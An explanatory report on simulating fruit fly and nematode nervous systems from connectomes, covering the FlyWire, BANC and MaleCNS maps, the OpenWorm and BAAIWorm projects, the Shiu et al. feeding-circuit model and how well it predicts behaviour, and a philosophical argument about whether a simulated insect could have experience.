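# Simulated flies and worms built from connectomes, and whether they could inherit insect consciousness

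## What is being simulated, and what is the question about consciousness?

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops on the way to clean its antennae, and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the computer model of a fly's brain that sends the commands to start and steer these movements. Some biologists and philosophers think that real insects have simple experiences. If they are right, could a copy of an insect's nervous system running on a computer have those experiences too?

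These models start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have completed connectomes for a nematode worm and, between 2024 and 2026, for the brain and nerve cord of the adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. They turn the map into equations, run them on a computer, and in some projects connect the model to a body in a physics simulator.

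### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. In the standard picture, which the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a neuron adds up its inputs until its voltage reaches a threshold, then fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels along the cell to its synapses, the contact points with other neurons, where the cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter. This chemical shifts the receiving neuron's voltage, either towards the threshold (excitation) or in a way that makes firing less likely (inhibition).

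Whether a neuron excites or inhibits the next one depends mostly on the transmitter it releases. In the fly, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), acetylcholine excites and GABA inhibits, while glutamate can do either but mostly inhibits in the brain. The effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors, as *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* points out.

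Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, found that sending and receiving sites are mixed together on most branches of fly neurons, unlike in the textbook neuron, where signals enter at one end and leave at the other. A single sending site usually faces several receiving sites, and the researchers count each such pair as one synapse. All the synapses from neuron A to neuron B make up a connection. Most connections have fewer than ten synapses, but 15,837 have more than a hundred, and the largest has over 2,400. Most models use these synapse counts in place of the real strength of a connection, which nobody has measured for more than a small part of the brain.

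### Making a connectome

Researchers begin a connectome by dissecting out a nervous system, staining it with heavy metals and cutting it into very thin slices. For the most recent female fly map, described in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) cut 7,010 slices, each about 45 nanometres thick, and photographed them in an electron microscope at a resolution of 4 nanometres. That is fine enough to show a neuron's thin branches and the tiny packets of transmitter inside them.

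Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional block and traces each cell through it. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one method, the flood-filling network, in which a neural network starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object. Tracing programs typically make mistakes by fusing two neurons into one or breaking one neuron into pieces. People have to find and repair these errors by hand, and this proofreading is the slow part. It took about 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain and 38.6 for the map by Bates and colleagues. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the male fly's reconstruction took 44 years of labour.

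Dorkenwald and colleagues put 826 finished neurons through another round of proofreading and found agreement of 99.2% by volume on a standard accuracy score. The synapse data are weaker. Software detects synapses automatically, and the team then has to attach each one to a neuron on both sides. They did this for 93.7% of the sending sites but only 44.7% of the receiving sites, since most receiving sites sit on thin twigs that are often disconnected from their neuron in the reconstruction. They still expect to have nearly all connections with more than nine synapses. In their own analyses they ignore connections with fewer than five, because many of the smallest may be false detections.

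The last step is to give each connection a plus or minus sign, depending on whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. Electron microscope images do not directly show which transmitter a synapse uses, so researchers train a classifier to predict it from the small volume of image around the sending site. Dorkenwald and colleagues took their predictions from *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024), pooled them over all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, and assigned the neuron a single transmitter. They call this assumption provisional because some fly neurons release more than one. If the classifier mistakes an inhibitory neuron for an excitatory one, every output of that neuron will have the wrong sign in the model.

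### The maps

Four connectomes matter for the simulations, among them FlyWire, BANC and MaleCNS. FlyWire is the 2024 map of a female fly's brain by Dorkenwald and colleagues. BANC, short for Brain And Nerve Cord, is the map by Bates and colleagues. MaleCNS is the map of a male fly's central nervous system by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, published in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The BANC synapse total comes from the LIMES Institute's *The complete central nervous system connectome of the fruit fly*, and the MaleCNS total comes from Januszewski and Jain.

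| Map | Animal | Sex | Parts covered | Neurons | Synapses | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm connectome | *C. elegans* | Hermaphrodite | Whole nervous system | 302 | About 10,000 | 1986 |
| FlyWire | Fruit fly | Female | Brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | October 2024 |
| BANC | Fruit fly | Female | Brain and ventral nerve cord | 155,916 | About 40 million | June 2026 |
| MaleCNS | Fruit fly | Male | Brain and ventral nerve cord | About 166,700 | 125 million | September 2026 |

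FlyWire stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which holds the circuits and motor neurons for the legs and wings. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on BANC, told The Transmitter that the earlier maps were "kind of a brain in a vat" (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). The two newer maps, however, lack the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system. BANC is missing about 9,390 cells as a result, most of them light-sensing.

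The gap between 40 million and 125 million in the synapse column probably has more to do with image quality and reconstruction than with differences between the flies. FlyWire's software detected around 130 million synapses in the female brain, of which 54.5 million connect two proofread neurons. In BANC, only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides.

Neuron counts also vary, even for the same brain. Published figures for FlyWire run from about 125,000 to 140,000 because they come from different versions of the map, not because of a disagreement over how many neurons a fly has. Lin and colleagues used an earlier snapshot with 127,978 neurons; the version Dorkenwald and colleagues describe has 139,255, and most of the added cells are photoreceptors. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built the brain model behind Eon's fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model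 reveals sensorimotor processing*, they write of "more than 125,000 neurons", and they modelled 127,400. Eon Systems gives approximately 140,000 for the same model, while press coverage such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* kept the lower figure.

Shiu and colleagues also call their map a "central brain" connectome, which can mislead. Strictly, the central brain excludes the optic lobes, which process vision, and only 32,388 neurons in FlyWire lie entirely within it. Another 77,536 lie entirely within the optic lobes and the small ganglion that serves the fly's three simple eyes, so more than half of the neurons in a "whole-brain" fly model belong to the early stages of vision.

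Each fly map also records one animal, while the worm's combines several. Fly brains are fairly uniform, though. When the FlyWire teams compared their map with an earlier partial map from another female, cell types and strong connections largely matched. The mushroom bodies, where smells and other stimuli acquire learned value, were an exception because their main neurons vary a good deal between individuals. MRC LMB also reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain either exist only in males or take a different form in females. A model built from a single map can therefore reasonably represent a typical fly of that sex, but it is less reliable for anything that depends on what a particular fly has learned.

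### Connectome, simulation and emulation

A connectome does nothing by itself. Mineault describes it as a matrix, a table in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if neuron *j* is inhibitory. Almost all the entries are zero. Lin and colleagues calculate that about 16 in every 100,000 possible connections exist, counting only those with at least five synapses.

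A simulation adds rules to the connectome for how activity changes over time. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, a spike in one neuron changes the voltage of the next by an amount proportional to the synapse count, and a neuron that reaches its threshold fires. The connectome supplies the synapse counts and signs, but everything else must come from other sources. Mineault lists the true strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron among the things the connectome lacks.

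A simulation reproduces some features of a system, whereas an emulation reproduces all the features that matter for a stated purpose, though people often use the words interchangeably. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, summarizing whole-brain emulation: "Copy a biological brain, neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse, and run it." He presented the virtual fly as the first embodied case. The company's technical account is more cautious, calling the fly a research and demonstration platform and listing learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger among the features that are largely missing.

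Under the stricter definition, whether a model is an emulation depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to predict whether a fly will extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with, when it tastes sugar, a researcher can compare the model with the fly and add detail until the predictions are good enough. There is no such test for whether a model reproduces the fly's experience, because people don't agree on which features matter. Theories of consciousness are largely competing proposals about what those features are.

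### What "subjective experience" means

An animal has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that animal, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's now-standard phrase. Many writers call this "consciousness" or "sentience", although some use "sentience" only for the capacity to feel good or bad. Even a faint sense of warmth would count as subjective experience, which does not require language, thoughts about oneself, or anything as rich as a human emotion.

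Consciousness is different from detecting things and reacting to them. When sugar touches a fly's proboscis, taste neurons fire, other neurons relay the signal, and motor neurons extend the proboscis. A neuroscientist could describe every step without settling whether the sugar tastes of anything to the fly. The same problem applies to the virtual fly, even though its programmers can read the state of every model neuron at every moment.

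### The argument in three premises

The case for experience in a simulated insect takes the following form:

1. Insects have subjective experience, and they have it because of certain features of their nervous systems.
2. The simulation has those features.
3. Having those features is enough for experience, even in a computer.

If all three are true, the simulation has subjective experience. The first premise depends on biology and theories of consciousness. Its best-known version concerns the central complex, a group of regions in the middle of the insect brain that tracks the animal's heading and helps choose where it goes. The second is about particular models, so whether it is true can change with each new release. The third is a philosophical claim. Functionalists accept something like it, since they hold that what a system's parts do and how they interact determine its mental states,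 whatever the parts are made of.

The phrase "those features" must keep the same meaning throughout the argument. FlyWire covers the whole brain, so the model by Shiu and colleagues includes the neurons of the central complex. But if a real fly has experience because of something its central complex does, such as combining sensory information with information about the fly's own movement, then the second premise requires the model neurons to do the same thing, not just to be wired correctly.

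Rejecting any one premise stops the argument, but it does not show that the simulation feels nothing. If real flies have no experience, they give us no reason to think a simulated fly does, but a computer might still have experience for reasons unrelated to insects. If today's models lack the relevant features, we can conclude that they have no experience only if nothing can have experience without those features. And if running the right computation is not enough, a machine that also had whatever is missing, perhaps a particular physical structure, might still have experience.

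The same holds for degrees of belief. Someone might give the first premise a probability of 50%, the second 10% if the first is true, and the third 50% if the first two are true. With these invented numbers, the probability that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The probability that the simulation has experience is at least that high, and could be higher because the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false.

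Mineault wrote his post in September 2026, after the release of MaleCNS had prompted many online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Some people worried that someone might be torturing the flies. He answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He points out that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that in several of them the connectome is irrelevant. These are good reasons to doubt the second premise for those programs, and they leave the claim that the programs have experience unsupported. To conclude that the programs are not conscious, he would also need to show that a system without such a loop, or without realistic wiring, cannot have experience.

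## Why has a worm with 302 neurons not yet been fully simulated?

Nobody has yet built a simulated *Caenorhabditis elegans* that matches a real one across its normal range of behaviour, although biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986. This nematode, about a millimetre long, should be the easiest animal to simulate from its wiring. It has 302 neurons, and the fly brain in FlyWire has about 460 times as many. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), the worm's neurons are identifiable and consistent from one individual to the next, so researchers can pool results from many animals.

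### What OpenWorm built

The best-known attempt began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student, noticed the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had put together the team that became OpenWorm, according to Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains*. One of the project's long-term goals was to reproduce the worm's behaviour in a variety of environments so well that it would be statistically indistinguishable from a real worm's (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015, *The OpenWorm Project*). Volunteers do much of the work. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reported more than 90 contributors from 16 countries and no central source of funding.

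The project has two main programs, c302 for the nervous system and Sibernetic for the body. c302 (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) lets users choose which neurons to include and how much detail to give them. At level A, each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire model, which sums its inputs, leaks charge and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Level B adds a running measure of each cell's activity and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Level C adds ion channels, the membrane pores that affect a cell's voltage by letting charged atoms through. Level D also models each neuron's branches, while the other levels treat the neuron as a single point.

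Level A suits the worm badly. In most worm neurons the voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the cell releases more or less transmitter accordingly, without firing spikes. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), the specification for the neural model, goes further and says that worm neurons do not fire spikes at all, although *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) cites evidence that a smell neuron called AWA does. OpenWorm's default is therefore a variant of level C with these smooth, or graded, synapses. The voltage *V* of each neuron follows the equation

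*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I*<sub>channels</sub> + *I*<sub>synapses</sub> + *I*<sub>gap</sub> + *I*<sub>external</sub>

where *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge and each *I* is an electric current. The connectome determines which other cells contribute to the synapse and gap-junction terms. For the rest, OpenWorm gives every chemical synapse the same baseline strength and every neuron the same four channel types, with properties borrowed from a model of worm muscle because measurements from neurons were scarce.

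*Three-dimensional simulation of the Caenorhabditis elegans body and muscle cells* (Palyanov, Khayrulin and Larson, 2018) introduced Sibernetic, a model that represents the worm's body as particles. *DD003* (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026) gives the current count as about 100,000: some 50,000 for the fluid inside the worm, 40,000 for the body wall and 10,000 for the surroundings. Springs connect the body-wall particles, and some of these springs act as muscles. The 96 muscle units lie in four strips that run the length of the worm, two along the back and two along the belly. When the units on one side contract, the body bends toward that side, and the fluid pressure inside keeps the body from collapsing.

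### From a nerve signal to a crawling worm

Sarma and colleagues describe one cycle of the combined program as it worked in 2018:

1. The researchers set the voltages of the neurons by hand.
2. c302 calculates how the neurons' signals change the voltage of the muscle cells, and how much calcium builds up inside them. In a real muscle, calcium triggers contraction.
3. Sibernetic turns each muscle's calcium level into a pulling force.
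4. Sibernetic then moves all the particles according to the forces on them, which gives the body a new shape.

Repeating the last three steps made the simulated worm bend and move, and the researchers could compare its outline with videos of real worms. Information flowed only from neurons to body, so the neurons received no signal when the worm bent or touched something. The simulation was therefore not yet a closed loop, in which the model's output moves the body and the movement changes what the model senses next. Sarma and colleagues judged their model's level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

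Gleeson and colleagues tried to replace the hand-set voltages with a working circuit for crawling forwards. They modelled 39 neurons: two command neurons called AVB, 18 motor neurons that excite muscles and 19 that inhibit them. In a five-second run, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm, but much of that pattern came from outside the connectome.

| Part of the crawling model | Where it came from |
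|---|---|
| Which cells connect | The connectome, except where the researchers overrode it |
| Strength of each connection | The same value for all |
| Excitation or inhibition | Assumptions chosen to produce crawling |
| Activity of the AVB neurons | A steady injected current |
| The crawling rhythm | Regular current pulses into the first motor neuron on each side |
| Bending of the head | Regular current pulses straight into 28 head muscles |
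| Spread of the bend along the body | Gap junctions, plus added links between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own posture |

The researchers supplied both the decision to crawl and the rhythm. The network carried that rhythm down the body, with back and belly muscles taking turns. This is a result about the circuit, but a weaker one than the video of a crawling worm suggests.

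Sibernetic matches real worms more closely, though the match is evidence about the simulated body. Palyanov and Khayrulin list a swimming frequency of 1.76–1.83 bends per second in the model, against 1.74 in real worms, and a crawling speed of 0.13–0.15 millimetres per second, within the real range of 0.1–0.3. A simulated body can match these figures whenever something activates its muscles in the right pattern. In an earlier version, described on ModelDB, the researchers made the worm crawl forwards and backwards by sending smooth, wave-like signals to groups of motor neurons.

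### OpenWorm in 2025 and 2026

The OpenWorm project is still active. Its undated list of updates includes a toolbox that lets c302 use any of several newer worm connectomes, and a prototype that uses language models to help check the simulation against published data. In a February 2026 roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) describes the core simulation as functional, with 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, but the simulation still had no feedback from the body to the neurons.

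The roadmap also says that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency fall within 15% of real values. But it describes the runs as 15 milliseconds long, and one crawling wave in Sibernetic takes about 2.7 seconds, so such a run covers roughly half of 1% of a wave, which is too little to measure wave frequency. Longer runs are possible, and an earlier release produced a film of five simulated seconds. However, the roadmap lists the software for comparing simulated with real movement as broken, and says that making a video of more than two seconds exhausts the computer's memory.

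OpenWorm planned to replace its model's identical neurons with neurons of 128 distinct classes by September 2026, and to add touch and chemical signalling outside synapses by December. Its final goal is to simulate a worm with all 959 of its body cells.

Some of the delay has little to do with neuroscience. The next round of repairs and infrastructure would take about 130 hours of work, according to the roadmap, and in February none of the five tasks had a named owner. John White, the lead author of the 1986 wiring paper, gave OpenWorm his share of a prize, and Larson announced in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the money would pay for an updated online worm atlas and for students' travel to conferences. A well-funded team could have fixed the broken software years ago, but it would then have run into the missing measurements, as the next project did.

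### BAAIWorm

In December 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm in *Nature Computational Science*. The model links a simulated worm's brain, body and environment in a closed loop. The National Biomedical Imaging Center announced it in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, and an earlier version was called *MetaWorm*. BAAIWorm covers 136 of the 302 neurons, which were chosen because earlier studies had linked them to sensing or movement.

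According to the passage reproduced in Lifeboat's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), the team first collected data on the shapes of the neurons, their ion channels, electrical recordings from single cells, the connectome and the activity of the whole network. They used these data to build detailed neurons with realistic branches, then connected them. The resulting model had an accurate structure but unrealistic activity, so the researchers tuned it until its network activity resembled recordings from real worms.

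BAAIWorm's neurons were far more detailed than c302's default cells, and its team had the wiring, but the network did not behave like a worm's until they fitted it to recordings of the activity they wanted to reproduce.

The body needs less computation than Sibernetic's. Palyanov and Khayrulin describe it as a mesh of 3,341 small tetrahedra with 96 muscles, which runs in real time at 30 frames per second. To get that speed, Zhao and colleagues calculated only simple thrust and drag on the worm's surface and left out the flow of the surrounding fluid. They placed the worm in a three-dimensional space with an attractive target. Its senses fed the model neurons, the neurons drove the muscles, and each movement changed what it sensed next. The worm zigzagged towards the target, as real worms do.

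Zhao and colleagues then altered the network's structure to see how this affected its activity and the worm's movement. Such experiments can show that the tuned model relies on its connections, but not that the behaviour requires the real wiring. The researchers had tuned the network with that wiring in place, and almost any tuned system works less well when damaged. A fairer comparison would be to scramble the wiring first, tune the scrambled network just as carefully, and see whether the simulated worm also finds the target.

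Other models make the trade-off between detail and coverage differently. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* presents modWorm, software that joins the complete connectome to modules for muscles, posture and feedback from the body. It reproduces known responses such as moving forwards and backwards. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of models that join nervous systems to bodies, describes a common weakness, which is that modellers leave important properties of the body, such as how strongly a muscle responds to a command, as free parameters because they are hard to measure.

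### What the 1986 map left out

The first problem was that the worm's wiring diagram was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports a major gap in the 1986 data on connections in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerve fibres along the belly that contains most of the motor neurons for crawling. The researchers combined those data with new electron microscope images to fill the gap, but warned that wiring diagrams alone may not be enough to understand what a nervous system does.

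A complete map would still not show how strong each connection is, and often not whether it excites or inhibits. c302 treats a neuron as inhibitory if it releases GABA and as excitatory otherwise, which its makers call a first approximation. This rule ignores the receiving cell's receptors, so it will sometimes be wrong. Gleeson and colleagues had to set it aside in their crawling circuit and assume that one group of motor neurons excites some of its partners and inhibits others.

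Researchers also know little about the neurons themselves. They can measure how a cell responds to current by pressing a fine glass pipette against its membrane and recording from it directly, a method called patch clamp. The worm's neurons are tiny, and according to OpenWorm's *DD002*, about 121 of the 128 neuron classes have no patch-clamp data. For many ion channels, Sarma and colleagues had to use measurements from related channels in other animals.

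Modellers can estimate missing numbers by searching for values that make the simulated worm behave correctly, but many different sets of values work. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, looked for the smallest circuit that could steer a worm towards salt. They searched the connectome for paths from the neurons that detect chemicals to the motor neurons of the neck, pruned the result, and fitted the unknown properties to the worm's behaviour. This produced a collection of working models with the same wiring but different properties for the neurons and synapses.

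Even the general type of mechanism behind a behaviour can remain unknown. Worms switch between crawling forwards and reversing at times that look random. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* surveys earlier explanations of this switching. Some models include real randomness, while others produce the same statistics from a network that follows fixed rules but is hard to predict. Someone watching only the simulated worm could not tell which kind of model was controlling it.

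### Signals that do not follow the wiring

If behaviour cannot show how the neurons work, researchers can measure how the neurons affect each other. Randi, Sharma, Dvali and Leifer (2023) did this for most of the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in genetically modified worms, while a microscope recorded calcium levels, a sign of activity, in the other neurons. By combining data from many animals, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons. For each pair, they measured whether activating the first neuron changed the second's activity, and if so, in which direction, how strongly and how fast.

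The responses differed from those predicted by a model based on the anatomy. This alone could mean just that the model used poor guesses for the strengths and signs of the synapses, so the researchers repeated the experiment in a mutant strain, *unc-31*, whose neurons have trouble releasing neuropeptides. These small protein-like molecules can drift away from the cell that releases them and act on any neuron with a matching receptor, even if the two cells share no synapse. Some signals present in normal worms were missing in the mutants. A number of these were between neurons with no direct connection, and some arrived in less than a second. Neuropeptides therefore seem to do some of the same work as ordinary synapses, although people often think of them as a slow background influence on mood or hunger.

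The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than anatomical models did. But it is based on calcium measurements, and calcium changes more slowly than voltage. A signal may also pass through several other neurons before reaching the second one, so an entry in the atlas does not necessarily mean a direct connection.

OpenWorm now intends to test simulations against these data. For a simulation to pass, the pattern of correlations between its neurons must correlate with the measured pattern at more than 0.5. This is a modest threshold, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

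*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps where neuropeptide signals could travel. The map is based on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons carry each receptor, which peptides activate which receptors in laboratory tests, and where the cells are. OpenWorm takes from this work a figure of 31,479 peptide-receptor interactions, several times the number of synapses in the 1986 map. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the synapses are physical contacts seen under a microscope, while the peptide interactions are routes that the chemistry would allow. Finding out whether and when the worm uses a given route requires an experiment like the one by Randi and colleagues.

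Peptide signalling also makes the problem of modelling neurons as identical worse. A neuron can respond to a peptide only if it has the right receptor, and a model in which all 302 cells are alike can't represent which neurons have which receptors. OpenWorm's roadmap therefore schedules the peptide network after the 128 cell classes.

### Measuring every neuron

A group of neuroscientists has proposed a project to collect the missing data systematically and reverse engineer the entire worm. The project aims to find every neuron's input-output function, a rule that gives the neuron's response to any combination of signals from the others. Researchers would activate neurons with light in many different patterns and record how the rest of the nervous system responds. After a very large number of experiments on many animals, they would use machine learning to find a model that fits all the results.

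The worm suits this plan because it is transparent, so light can reach every neuron and come back out. Each neuron also has a recognizable counterpart in every other worm, so an experiment on one animal can supply what an experiment on another missed. Researchers can already tell which neuron is which using NeuroPAL, a strain of worm with fluorescent colours. OpenWorm has added NeuroPAL to its data.

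Stimulating neurons in patterns matters because neurons do not simply add up their inputs. Suppose that neuron C responds only when A and B are active together. Activating A alone and then B alone will show no effect on C, and a model built on those results will be wrong about C. The atlas by Randi and colleagues, which activated one neuron at a time, is a large first step towards the proposal, but it cannot reveal most such combinations. With 302 neurons there are 45,451 pairs to activate together, and about 4.5 million groups of three, so even in this project researchers would have to choose their experiments well and use the model to predict the remaining results.

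Measuring activity alone may not be enough either, because a worm's responses change with hunger, temperature and recent experience. A function fitted to well-fed worms on a microscope slide may fail for a starving worm in soil, unless researchers measure worms in both conditions or include the chemical state that makes the difference.

### What this means for larger brains

An ordinary computer can easily simulate 302 point neurons, so computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating the worm. The heavy calculations in OpenWorm are for the body. A faster computer will help even less with a fly, which has far more synapses whose strength has not been measured.

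In other respects the fly may be easier to simulate. Many of its neurons fire spikes, so a simple integrate-and-fire model is a more reasonable starting point than it is for the worm. Its neurons also fall into types with many near-identical members, particularly in the visual system, so one good measurement can apply to hundreds of cells. Predicting a single reflex also doesn't require a working model of the whole animal. The history of worm simulation counts against the claim that a connectome is enough for a complete emulation, but a fly model could still predict the behavior of particular circuits well.

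For both worms and flies, convincing movement is weak evidence that a model's neurons work like the animal's. OpenWorm produced crawling from an imposed rhythm, and BAAIWorm produced foraging after extensive tuning. With enough training, even a worm's connectome can drive a simulated fly body. To test the neurons themselves, researchers need to compare them with recordings from the animal, ideally under conditions they did not use for tuning.

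This affects the second premise of the argument for experience in a simulated insect, that the simulation has the features that matter. In worms, identical wiring can support different patterns of neural activity, whether or not worms have any experience, so a correct wiring diagram is not enough to establish that premise for a fly.

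## How does a map of the fly's brain become a running model?

As with the worm, running a fly connectome requires values for neuron and synapse properties that the map lacks. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the brain the same values. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) set the values by training a model of the visual system to detect motion. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues repeatedly drew random values for a nerve-cord model and looked for results that kept appearing.

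### The same equations for every neuron

The brain model by Shiu and colleagues uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and a second quantity *g*, which tracks the input it has recently received. Two equations describe how they change:

*τ*<sub>m</sub> d*v*/d*t* = *v*<sub>0</sub> − *v* + *g*

*τ*<sub>s</sub> d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

The first equation pulls the voltage towards *v*<sub>0</sub> + *g*, so a neuron without input drifts back to its resting voltage *v*<sub>0</sub>. The second makes each input fade. When a neuron spikes, *g* in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 mV per synapse if the spiking neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron spikes when its voltage reaches the threshold. Its voltage then drops back to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

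| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, *v*<sub>0</sub> | −52 mV |
| Threshold for firing | −45 mV |
| Time constant of the membrane, *τ*<sub>m</sub> | 20 ms |
| Time constant of the synapse, *τ*<sub>s</sub> | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Jump in *g* per synapse | 0.275 mV |

All of these values except the last come from earlier models and recordings of fly neurons. The researchers chose the last, 0.275 mV, so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis, fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. Mineault calls models of this kind "YOLO sims" because they skip the usual step of fitting the neurons to data.

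The signs come from the transmitter predictions. If the classifier assigns GABA or glutamate to more than half of a neuron's sending sites, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory. It treats all others as excitatory, including the roughly 7% that the classifier labels as releasing dopamine, octopamine or serotonin.

To see what the numbers mean, suppose that a resting neuron receives a single spike through *n* excitatory synapses. Solving the two equations gives its voltage *t* milliseconds after the input arrives:

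*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub> = 0.275*n* × ⅓ (e<sup>−*t*/20</sup> − e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>) mV

The rise in voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.158 × 0.275*n*, or roughly 0.043*n* mV, where *n* is the number of active synapses. It stays well below 0.275*n* because the input fades faster than the membrane can respond. Ten synapses raise the voltage by 0.43 mV. The voltage must rise by 7 mV for the neuron to fire, which takes about 162 synapses active at once.

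Few connections in the fly brain are nearly that large, so a model neuron usually fires only when many partners are active together or when the same ones fire repeatedly. If the inputs fire 100 times a second, *g* averages about 0.14*n* mV, and 51 synapses are enough to raise the average voltage to the threshold.

No neuron in the model fires until the researchers stimulate something. This makes the results easy to trace, but inhibiting a silent neuron therefore has no effect.

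### From sugar to the proboscis

FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, so it lacks the complete circuit for most behaviours. Feeding is an exception, because the taste neurons end in the brain and the motor neurons of the proboscis are also there. One of these motor neurons, MN9, lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so Shiu and colleagues could compare MN9's firing in the model with a visible movement in real flies.

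The researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at random moments, at average rates between 10 and 200 spikes a second, and ran 30 simulations of one second each. At the lowest rate, 45 of the 127,400 model neurons responded, and at the highest rate, 455 did. The activity reached MN9, and the MN9 on the opposite side fired more than the one on the same side. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which bend the proboscis towards the food.

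MN9's firing is weak evidence for the model because the researchers set the strength of the synapses to make it respond, although it almost never did when they shuffled the connection weights. A better test is whether the model identifies the right neurons between the sugar neurons and MN9. The researchers activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons on its own to see whether MN9 fired, and silenced each one while the sugar neurons were active. The model predicted that 47 neurons respond to sugar and can activate MN9. For 14 of these, it predicted that silencing the neuron would cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth at some level of sugar.

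Earlier experiments on flies had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and trigger extension of the proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight activated MN9. Flies need five of the ten for a normal response to sugar, but only three of those five were needed in the model.

The model also produced an unexpected result. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons reduced MN9's firing, as bitter-sensing neurons do, but did not stop it when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate the Ir94e neurons in real flies (optogenetics). The flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still responded to a strong solution. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons abolished the response to both solutions.

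A second circuit, for cleaning the antennae, shows why running a map can be more useful than just reading it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to a neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Judging by the counts alone, both groups should activate aBN1, but only the first did, both in the model and in imaging of real flies. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. When the researchers silenced those three in the model, the second group activated aBN1 too. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly. The researchers had set the synaptic strength using the feeding circuit, so the grooming results test the model more fairly than MN9's response to sugar does.

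### What the 91% and the 95% measure

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions in flies, and 91% held. Most of these predictions came from one screen, in which they used light to activate 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the rostrum. They counted the model as predicting movement if activating the same cells in the simulation made MN9 fire at all.

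| | Rostrum moved in flies | Rostrum did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 cell types | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. This is probably where Eon Systems got the figure in the announcement of its virtual fly, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which credits the model with having "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure makes the model look better than it is, because most cell types in the screen have no effect on the rostrum. Someone who answered "no movement" every time would have been right about 92 of the 106, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Ten of the eleven were correct, and they identified ten of the fourteen cell types that do move the rostrum. Excluding the screen, 84% of the remaining predictions were correct.

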